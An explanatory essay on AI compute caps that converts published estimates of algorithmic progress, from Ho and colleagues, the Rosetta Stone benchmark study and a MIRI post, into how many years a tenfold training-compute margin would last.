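# How many years of algorithmic progress a tenfold margin in training compute buys

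## What a tenfold margin is and how a yearly rate becomes years

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single multiplication or addition. Large training runs in 2026 use around 10^26 FLOP. More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, so several groups have proposed a compute cap, which is an agreed upper limit on the training compute of any one model.

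A cap on training compute protects people only if it is below the amount of compute at which dangerous models become possible. The margin is the ratio of that amount to the cap. If dangerous models become possible at 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^25 FLOP, the margin is tenfold.

A margin in training compute shrinks over time because researchers keep finding better training methods and better data. A result that takes 10^26 FLOP this year will take less next year. This fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is called algorithmic progress. Once it reaches a factor of ten, a run that the cap permits can match the run that looked dangerous on the day of signing, and the margin is gone. How soon that happens depends on the yearly rate of progress, and published estimates of that rate differ widely.

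### What a cap counts

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They define a training run to include both pretraining (the first training on a large dataset, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text) and later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while a developer can count the operations in advance. They set the cap low partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress, but they could not state the size of that margin because, as they concede, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

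FLOP and FLOPS are often confused. FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOPS is a speed, the number of operations per second (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 white paper on pausing AI development). An agreement can set its limit in either unit (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026), but the caps discussed below are all amounts. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that pace, the same 16 chips would need about 190 years for 10^26 FLOP, and 10,000 H100s would need about 16 weeks.

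Cheaper chips do not shrink a margin in training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) separates two trends: the computation a dollar buys grows by about 1.3 times a year, while algorithmic efficiency improves by about 3 times a year. Cheaper computation lets more organisations afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, but only better algorithms change what a run of that size can produce.

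Anthropic's policy recommendations have moved by the same tenfold step, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. When it supported California's AI bill SB 53, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 instead, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Larger models would be regulated rather than banned. One reason for the change is that the higher threshold misses capable models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records.

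### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains algorithmic progress with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical one. An upward-sloping line shows the capability that the methods of a given date reach at each level of compute. A better method shifts the line to the left because it reaches the same capability with less compute, and the length of the shift is the efficiency gain.

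The same shift also puts the new line above the old one at any fixed amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress in both ways, as a fall in the compute needed for a given capability and as growth in the capability that a given compute budget yields. People under a cap would notice the growth, since models would keep improving while the largest permitted runs stayed the same size. But how long a margin lasts should be measured by the fall in required compute, because a margin is a ratio between two amounts of compute.

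Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. If methods have become four times as efficient since a treaty was signed, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so it performs as well as a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have at the signing. A tenfold margin is gone when the effective compute of a run at the cap is ten times its actual compute.

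Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because better data may account for more of the gain than better algorithms do. The source of the saving doesn't matter for a cap, so here "algorithmic progress" covers both.

### The conversion

Let g be the yearly efficiency factor, meaning how many times less training compute the same performance needs after one year. If g is 2, the requirement halves each year. After t years it has fallen by a factor of g multiplied by itself t times, or g^t. The tenfold margin runs out when

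g^t = 10, which gives t = 1 / log10(g).

This t is the number of years per tenfold. Some researchers state their results as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed to halve. Ten is 2 to the power 3.32, so a tenfold fall takes 3.32 halvings. Years per tenfold therefore equals 3.32 times the halving time in years.

| Yearly efficiency factor (g) | Halving time (months) | Years per tenfold |
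|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 17.7 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 3.3 |
| 2.8 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 0.56 |

Scher and Thiergart write that with algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. This roughly matches the formula, which gives 2.1 years for a tenfold fall at that rate. After exactly two years, the model would need about 1,100 chips.

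The number of years changes quickly among the low rates at the top of the table and slowly among the high rates at the bottom. Moving from 1.6 to 2 removes a year and a half, even though theổchange is no bigger than a small correction to a noisy measurement. A huge disagreement about how AI research is going, such as 10 versus 60, changes the result by only a little over five months. Whether the slow estimates are right therefore matters more for the lifetime of a cap than which of the fast ones is right.

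For a margin of any other size M, the time is log10(M) / log10(g).

### One margin at three rates

Suppose governments sign an agreement on 1 January 2027 that caps training compute at 10^25 FLOP. Their advisers judge that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP with the training methods available then.

At a slow rate, with g at 1.6, the old 10^26 run needs 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 3.9 × 10^25 after two and 1.5 × 10^25 after four. It reaches the cap after 4.9 years, in November 2031. With g at 2.8, the requirement is 3.6 × 10^25 after one year and 1.3 × 10^25 after two, and it reaches the cap in late March 2029. With g at 10, the margin lasts until 1 January 2028, and inspectors may quite possibly still be counting chips then. On each of these dates, a developer with the best available methods who uses all the permitted compute can train a model as capable as the one the advisers feared.

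A hundredfold margin, with the cap at 10^24, doubles each of these times. It adds another 4.9 years at the slow rate, 2.2 at the middle rate and one at the fast rate, so the cap would hold until October 2036, June 2031 or January 2029. Each further factor of ten adds the same number of years but makes the models that people may still train ten times smaller. Small adjustments to a cap therefore matter little. Doubling a tenfold margin to twentyfold adds one halving time, which is eight months at the middle rate.

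The other way to gain time is to slow the research, and the formula lets us compare the two. Cutting g from 4 to 2 doubles how long a tenfold margin lasts, from 1.7 years to 3.3. Keeping g at 4 and lowering the cap from 10^25 to 10^24 also gives 3.3 years. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues both sets a low cap and restricts research on more efficient training, because they argue that ordinary consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous.

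A cap can also be lowered. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, writes that a threshold must come down once dangerous models can be trained beneath it. To preserve a tenfold margin from the outset, the cap has to be divided by g every year. At the middle rate, it would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the start of 2028 and 1.3 × 10^24 a year later. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. Whether two rival governments would keep agreeing to cuts of that size every year is a political question. If they do not agree, the years per tenfold are how long they have before the margin is gone.

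### Why averages mislead

Suppose that one credible study finds twofold progress a year, another finds tenfold, and there is no reason to favour either. Each rate should be converted to years before averaging. A tenfold margin equals 3.3 years of progress at the first rate and 1.0 year at the second, for a mean of 2.2 years. Averaging the rates first gives sixfold progress a year, which the table converts to 1.3 years, about ten months less.

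The cause is the curve noted above. Slow rates add far more years than fast rates take away, and averaging the rates hides this. In the example, a single rate of about 2.9 would give 2.2 years, and that rate is much closer to the slow study than to the fast one. Taking the geometric mean of the rates (the square root of 2 × 10, or about 4.5) only partly corrects the problem, giving 1.5 years. The geometric mean would be the correct average if progress ran at 2 times in some years and 10 times in others. Two such years together would cut the requirement twentyfold, as would two years at 4.5. But the two studies give rival estimates of one steady rate, so at most one is right and their rates do not combine in this way.

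Medians and the ends of intervals are safer to convert. A faster rate always means a shorter time, so the median rate gives the median time, the fastest rate in a range gives the shortest time, and the slowest gives the longest. Epoch AI collected estimates of progress in pretraining whose error bars together span about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. A tenfold gain would take about 24 years at the slowest of these rates and about five months at the fastest.

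The average rate may not be the best one for setting a cap, even if it is correct. If a margin that runs out early would do much more harm than a cap that is stricter than necessary, the fast end of the range deserves more weight than its probability alone would give it. This extra weight is a judgment about risk, and it should be added after the conversion into years so that others can see it.

### Two assumptions

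The formula treats g as constant, but real progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. An advance of that size the day after signing would reduce a tenfold margin to 1.4-fold, and further progress at 3 times a year would use up the rest in less than four months. Scher and colleagues worry about such jumps particularly because there might be little warning, whereas steady progress at 3 times a year would give plenty.

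The cap might also change the rate of algorithmic progress, because some methods are discovered only by training large models, and a cap rules out those runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and counts how many took less compute to develop than a given cap would have allowed. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The paper presents the count as a preliminary measure, but it is a reason to doubt that a cap alone would stop a margin from shrinking. Whether the rates measured in earlier years still hold in 2026 is a separate empirical question.

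The other assumption is that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. This would make the old and new lines in Epoch AI's graph parallel, but they need not be. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might be 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in runs of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient in runs of 10^25. Counting in orders of magnitude, that design would use up about 4 percent of a tenfold margin if measured in the small runs, but 60 percent at the scale of the cap in the worked example. The formula needs the value of g that holds between the cap and the danger level, and most researchers have had to measure g at other scales. How much real savings grow with scale is one of the main points on which the estimates differ.

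Those estimates span nearly the whole table. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, so a tenfold margin would last 2.1 years at the slow end and just under seven months at the fast end. Slower estimates, near 1.6 times a year, stretch this to about five years. Epoch AI's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. A tenfold margin would then last one year, with a range of seven months to 3.3 years, though Epoch AI adds that its guess might be different on another day.

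## The estimate of about two years: language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress. Based on models released between 2012 and 2023, it estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the middle one in the worked example above, a tenfold margin lasts 2.2 years.

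The estimate is popular for good reasons. It draws on far more models than any single comparison could, and it avoids a problem with the first attempts to measure progress, which used image recognition.

### Earlier studies of image recognition

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later designs needed to match it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the images. They retrained most of the later networks from openly available code and counted the operations each one used before it reached that score. The best design of 2019, EfficientNet, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the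 training images, and each pass took half as many operations.

A 44-fold reduction in required training compute over seven years means the requirement halved about every 16 months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about 4.4 years, twice as long as the estimate for language models.

Small choices affected even this simple measurement. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its creators had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a 30-fold saving, which adds about half a year to the estimated time for a tenfold saving. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how strongly a network adjusts itself at each training step, which often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient but barely changed their final accuracy.

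Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, raised the more basic objection that the answer depends on the choice of benchmark and target score. The old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the new methods seem to save little. But the old methods might need an absurd amount of compute to reach a hard target, and then nearly all the improvement is attributed to better methods. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary about tenfold with the choice of target.

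The rate of progress also depends on the task. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the work by Hernandez and Brown, reports that the compute needed to reach a harder ImageNet target halved every 17 months, which is close to the original result and equals 4.7 years per tenfold reduction. In translation from English to French, a new design beat an older one with 61 times less compute after three years, or 1.7 years per tenfold reduction.

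A compute cap settles part of this choice, because the relevant target is whatever capability people considered dangerous when they set the cap. But nobody knows which score on which benchmark corresponds to that capability.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one equation to the scores, dates, training compute and amounts of data of more than a hundred networks, so they did not need to choose a target. They found a halving time of nine months, or 2.5 years for a tenfold gain. Their 95 percent interval runs from 4 to 25 months, or 1.1 to 6.9 years for a tenfold gain, so Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is well inside it.

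### Fitting progress into a scaling law

Erdil and Besiroglu then joined Ho and others to apply the same approach to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The analysis required each model's score, publication date, amount of training text and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and about 231 models had all four. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper.

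The scores measure how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Two of the three test collections, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, consist of Wikipedia articles, and the third, Penn Treebank, is older. Researchers have used all three for many years, so they can compare old models with new ones. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better.

Ho and colleagues began with a known scaling law, an equation that relates the loss L to the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

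L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The other letters are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the training text grows.

Ho and colleagues then made the equation depend on time by replacing N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the publication date. A model from 2022 therefore gets a lower predicted loss than one from 2016 with the same number of parameters and amount of text. The size of the difference depends on two rates of progress, which the researchers estimated from the data. They did not have to pick a target score, because every model's score contributes to the fit.

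The last step combines the two rates. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so gains in effective size and effective data multiply. If better methods double effective size every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, then over 24 months size doubles once and data doubles twice. Effective compute therefore doubles three times in that period, or once every eight months.

The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation. They tested each by leaving out a model, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting the missing score. Their preferred version accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in the left-out scores and gave a halving time of 8.4 months. The 95 percent interval, which they round to 5 to 14 months, corresponds to 1.4 to 3.9 years of progress per tenfold margin in compute.

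This result changed little under several variations of the analysis. The halving time was 8.0 months after allowing for differences in vocabulary size, which depends on how a model splits text into pieces, and 8.6 months when calculated a different way. The separate rates for size and data are much less certain. When the estimate for one goes up, the other goes down, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which improved more. The estimate of their combined effect is more stable, and a cap on training compute depends only on that combined effect.

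Ho and colleagues also tried the older method of picking a model and looking for later ones that matched it with less compute. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months with Megatron-LM as the target, every 5.9 months with GPT-2 and every 6.9 months with Gopher, equivalent to a tenfold reduction every 4.1, 1.6 and 1.9 years. The spread illustrates the problem that Erdil and Besiroglu had pointed out, but the results fall on both sides of the main estimate.

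### Why the interval widened

The version published at NeurIPS later in 2024 still gives a halving time of about eight months, but Ho and colleagues now report a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, or 0.55 to 6.1 years for a tenfold margin. This seems odd at first, because the new interval is wider than the earlier 95 percent interval, and a 90 percent interval would be narrower if nothing else had changed.

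The detailed results explain most of it:

| Estimate | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 2.3 (1.2–4.0) |
| Preprint, ten best equations together | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 (95%) | 2.2 (0.4–4.9) |
| Conference, preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 1.7 (0.9–3.1) |
| Conference, all selected equations together | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 (95%) | 2.1 (0.5–6.2) |

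The preprint's headline interval came from the preferred equation alone. The conference version's headline interval matches the one for many equations combined, which includes the uncertainty about which equation is right, although it is labeled a 90 percent interval in the abstract and a 95 percent interval in the body. The preprint already included a combined range that was nearly as wide, but not in its abstract. So the researchers mainly changed which interval they presented first.

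They also updated the data, which Epoch AI gives as the reason for the wider interval. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, found a bug in the code, but it made little difference to the numbers. The preferred equation's halving time fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months between the two versions, which shortens the time a tenfold margin lasts by almost eight months. That is a large shift for a revision of the same study, so the decimal in "2.2 years" deserves little weight.

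The wider interval is better to use for a cap, because nobody knows which equation is correct. But its fast end is hard to believe. If the compute needed had halved every two months, it would have fallen by a factor of about 10^16 between 2014 and 2023, and Ho and colleagues are themselves sceptical of such fast rates. At the slow end, with a halving every 22 months, it would have fallen only about 30-fold.

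Even the central estimate becomes doubtful over long periods. It implies a compute saving of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, but the researchers did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold saving in their data. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary on American export controls, applies the eight-month figure to twelve years and gets a saving of about 262,000-fold. A tenfold margin requires a much shorter extrapolation, so this problem matters less for a cap than for a forecast of the next decade.

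### Other estimates in the same range

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has guessed that progress runs at "maybe ~4x/year", or 1.7 years per tenfold gain. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) compares this with the 1.68x a year that Hernandez and Brown found when they worked with him at OpenAI, and he thinks progress has probably sped up a lot since then. Amodei can see results that outside researchers can't. However, he describes progress as a fall in the cost of training, so his guess may include gains from cheaper or better-used chips. Scher and Thiergart put the gain from cheaper computation at 1.3x a year, and removing it leaves about 3.1x a year, or two years per tenfold gain.

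*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay critical of both estimates, argues that Amodei and Ho's group appear to agree but are estimating different quantities. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, and usage falls to 40 percent because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring usage back to 60 percent. Amodei might count their work as a 1.5-fold gain, but the number of operations needed to train a given model has not changed. The essay's author admits to never having trained language models and offers this only as a guess at what Amodei means. The point about units is still right, and it means his figure supports the eight-month estimate less than it first appears to.

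A comparison of two OpenAI models avoids that difficulty. GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Results from earlier GPT models show how scores on this test rise with pretraining compute, so one can estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match the new score. Spreading that saving over the years between the models gives a yearly rate of progress. Epoch AI reports a rate of 2 to 5 times a year, or a tenfold gain every 1.4 to 3.3 years.

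This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on Wikipedia text or the equation that Ho's group used. But it comes from only one pair of models, and the range is wider than it looks, because over five years a rate of 2 compounds to 32-fold and a rate of 5 to about 3,100-fold. Developers may also have become better at preparing models for this kind of test, which would exaggerate the gain.

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), puts algorithmic progress at 2 to 6 times a year. At those rates, a tenfold margin would last 1.3 to 3.3 years. Although more than 100 experts contributed to the report, it adds no new measurement and takes the range from "a 2024 study". That study is very probably the one by Ho's group, because the preprint's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months converts to 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, and Ho was also one of the report's writers.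 The report's use of the estimate shows that it has become the standard one.

### Limits of the data

Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining, in models released up to 2023. They left out training after pretraining and techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step, which can make a model much more capable. A developer working under a cap could use both, and if they save additional compute, the margin runs out sooner than the pretraining rate suggests.

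The models were also small by today's standards. Of those with known training compute, about 80 percent used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. A cap at 10^25 FLOP is a thousand times the top of that range. In the equation, a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute at every size, but in later experiments, most of the measured gain came from a few changes that save more as training compute grows.

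Compute and methods also improved together over these years, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40 percent to better algorithms. Their equation treats all developers as equally good at any given date, which is false. Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction. Epoch AI concedes that algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated, which would lengthen the 2.2 years to about twenty.

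The eight-month figure is an average over a decade that included the arrival of the transformer. The conference version of the study raises the estimate of the compute saved by the transformer alone from 7.2-fold to 9.6-fold, which is nearly the full tenfold margin. Ho and colleagues also checked whether the rate of progress had changed. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but splitting the data at other years showed only slight differences, and they had too few models to detect a modest change.

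Finally, the study measures how well models predict text, whereas a compute cap is meant to limit dangerous capabilities. Some of the measured gain may come from letting models read more of the preceding text. The researchers roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from this was 10 to 60 percent as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. The study could also miss some progress, because training data chosen to improve a model's programming or mathematics may do little for its score on encyclopedia articles. A developer could therefore get much closer to a dangerous capability with the same compute while the loss on these tests hardly changed.

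## The estimates of about a year or less: models compared on benchmark scores

The eight-month halving time is based on how well models released up to 2023 predicted text. Since then, developers have put much more effort into post-training, which follows pretraining and teaches a model skills such as working through a problem step by step. Most people now judge models by their scores on benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, and researchers who measure progress by those scores mostly find faster rates. Of two studies from December 2025, one estimates that the required compute falls by a factor of about 6 each year, and the other estimates a factor of 16 to 60. A tenfold margin would last 1.3 years at the slowest of these rates and just under seven months at the fastest.

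Comparisons between single pairs of models suggest that algorithmic progress is fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute. Estimating a yearly rate of progress from such pairs is harder.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Weak models all score near zero on a benchmark and strong ones near 100 percent, so it separates only the models in between, and new models pass through that range within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one longer scale. Epoch AI, whose researchers wrote the paper with colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares the scale to chess ratings, which can describe both a player's strength and a puzzle's difficulty.

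Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50 percent on it. The slope determines how fast scores rise as models improve. The researchers looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 actual scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models don't need to have taken the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

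The units are arbitrary, so the paper sets the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so it doesn't assume any trend over time or with compute. It does assume that one number can describe a model's capability, which is only roughly true. For example, several Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on a visual one.

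### From capability to compute

The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. To separate the two, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They found three suitable families of four models each, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Llama 3.1).

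The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Using that k, the researchers worked out b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year among the most capable models of each date. At that rate, better methods take 1.3 years to match the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 6 each year. The 0.39 units that a tenfold margin holds back are a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

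The weak point is k, because it is determined by twelve models from one company and the three model families give different values. LLaMA 2 alone would imply progress of 4 times a year, or 1.7 years per tenfold margin, while Llama 3.1 alone would imply 20 times a year, or about nine months. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra compute than the older families did, so more of the industry's improvement has to be explained by better methods. The researchers are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the families, the yearly factor ranges from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

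The paper also tries other ways of doing the calculation:

| Calculation | Yearly efficiency factor | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach, most capable models of each date | 6 (1–50) | 1.3 (0.6 to no limit) |
| Main approach, most efficient models of each date | 9 (3–40) | 1.0 (0.6–2.1) |
| k from all models, most capable | 2.7 (1.1–6.5) | 2.3 (1.2–24) |
| k from all models, most efficient | 3.5 (2.6–4.8) | 1.8 (1.5–2.4) |
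| Regression on compute and date | 20 (7–40) | 0.8 (0.6–1.2) |
| Direct check, median | 10 (2–400) | 1.0 (0.4–3.3) |

For a cap on training compute, the most efficient models are a better guide than the most capable ones. A model can lead the field because its developer spent the most on compute, but a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP would want the methods that get the most out of each operation. For the most efficient models, the main approach gives about one year of algorithmic progress per tenfold margin in training compute.

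The rows that take k from all models give slower progress than the main approach, and the regression gives faster progress. This is again because compute and methods improved together. A single line through all the models ignores dates, so its estimate of the effect of compute includes some of the gains from better methods, and progress looks too slow. The regression includes dates, but there is little in the data to separate the two effects. The researchers avoided this problem by taking k from families with a fixed method, which left only twelve models.

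The main analysis leaves out distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model. The usual compute figures don't count the compute used to train that stronger model. Including distilled models barely changed the estimate of algorithmic progress, which came to 5 times a year, or 1.4 years per tenfold. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so the main analysis may still include some distilled models.

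### The direct check

For the last row of the table, which doesn't use k, the researchers found the first model within a narrow band of capability, 0.3 units wide. They then looked for later models in the same band that used less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to show how fast the compute requirement fell.

The ten bands with enough models gave yearly factors of 5, 3, 400, 300, 10, 40, 20, 10, 2 and 2, from the least capable band to the most capable. At these rates, a tenfold gain takes between about five months and 3.3 years. The scatter is more worrying because the bands overlap. The factor is 300 for capabilities from 1.3 to 1.6 but falls to 10 when the band moves up by 0.1. The two most capable bands, which are closest to the models a cap is meant to restrain, showed the slowest progress, although they contained only eight and six models.

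A fitted line can give the wrong rate of progress when companies differ in how efficiently they train their models, as the makers of GPT-5 and Grok 4 did. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as a month of progress in methods would imply an implausible saving of 5^12, or about 240 million times, over a year, and a tenfold margin would be gone in six weeks.

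The researchers consider this check less reliable than their main approach and put it in an appendix. Its median of 10 times a year is still close to the main results.

### The MIRI estimate

The fastest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses only the direct method. It is a post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher is also first author on the draft treaty discussed earlier. The post measures catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model has already reached. This progress may be slower under a cap that stops anyone from reaching that capability first.

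Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and averages their scores on ten benchmarks into one index. For each level of the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had needed, and fitted a line through these models.

At level 40, for example, six models set records between January and September 2025. The line through them falls by 1.22 powers of ten a year, a factor of about 16.5. If the slope is s powers of ten a year, then g = 10^s and log10(g) = s, so a tenfold margin equals 1/s years of progress. At level 40, that is 1/1.22, or 0.82 years.

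| Level of the index | Record-setting models | Powers of ten per year | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 55 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.3 |

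The median slope of 1.21 gives the lower headline figure of 16-fold a year, at which a tenfold margin would last 0.83 years. The higher figure comes from a weighted mean slope of 1.76, or 57-fold a year, which Scher rounds to 60. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last 0.57 years. In the weighted mean, Scher gave no weight to the three highest levels, which had only two records each, and less weight to the lowest two, because the data include few weak models from before 2023.

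Most of the gap between the two figures comes from level 45, where compute appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted mean drops to about 25-fold a year, or 0.72 years for a tenfold drop. Keeping the level but converting each slope to years before averaging, as recommended earlier, also gives 0.72 years. The 60-fold figure is therefore a poor summary of this table, and eight to ten months is a better one.

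Scher's own overall estimate is also lower than the headline figure. Taking other research into account, MIRI puts catch-up progress at a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. A tenfold margin would then last about nine months, with an 80 percent interval from about five months to 3.3 years.

### Did two inefficient models drive the result?

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe these models' developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When such a model is the first to reach a level, the line for that level starts too high, and the next ordinary model looks like a breakthrough in efficiency. Shah expected that without these two models, the method would give results similar to earlier studies.

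For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach level 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of Grok 3's estimated compute. Scher had already discussed this case in the post and agreed that a week of research couldn't have produced the reduction.

But when Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the median estimate was still a 16-fold fall in compute a year. The weighted mean dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold, which would make a tenfold margin last only about two weeks longer. Scher also noted that compute fell 16-fold to 26-fold a year at levels 30, 35 and 40, where neither model appears. At level 45, the fall was still steep without Grok 3, at about 3.5 powers of ten a year.

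Shah accepted that the claim was wrong as stated but preferred the median, noting that one or two models had still moved the weighted mean noticeably. That seems right, since the two models account for part of the 60-fold figure and almost none of the 16-fold one.

Shah had other reasons to think both figures are too high. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into their training data. The Rosetta Stone paper offers some evidence on tuning. It compared capabilities measured on benchmarks that AI companies report with capabilities measured on benchmarks they ignore. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the first group, but random groupings produced a gap that large about a fifth of the time. Tuning may have raised scores, but the paper found no clear sign of a large effect.

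Reasoning models raise a different issue because they write long chains of working before they answer, so they use more compute per run. As a check on the trend, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about an eleventh of the training compute. The newer model also produced about seven times as much text while taking the tests, and Scher estimates that running them cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. A cap on training compute doesn't limit the compute used to run a model, so the reduction in training compute still counts against the margin. But an estimate of how much training methods have improved would have to allow for the extra compute used in running the newer model. When Scher compared the two models without post-training, on a different set of benchmarks,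 they were about equally capable, so reasoning doesn't explain the whole reduction.

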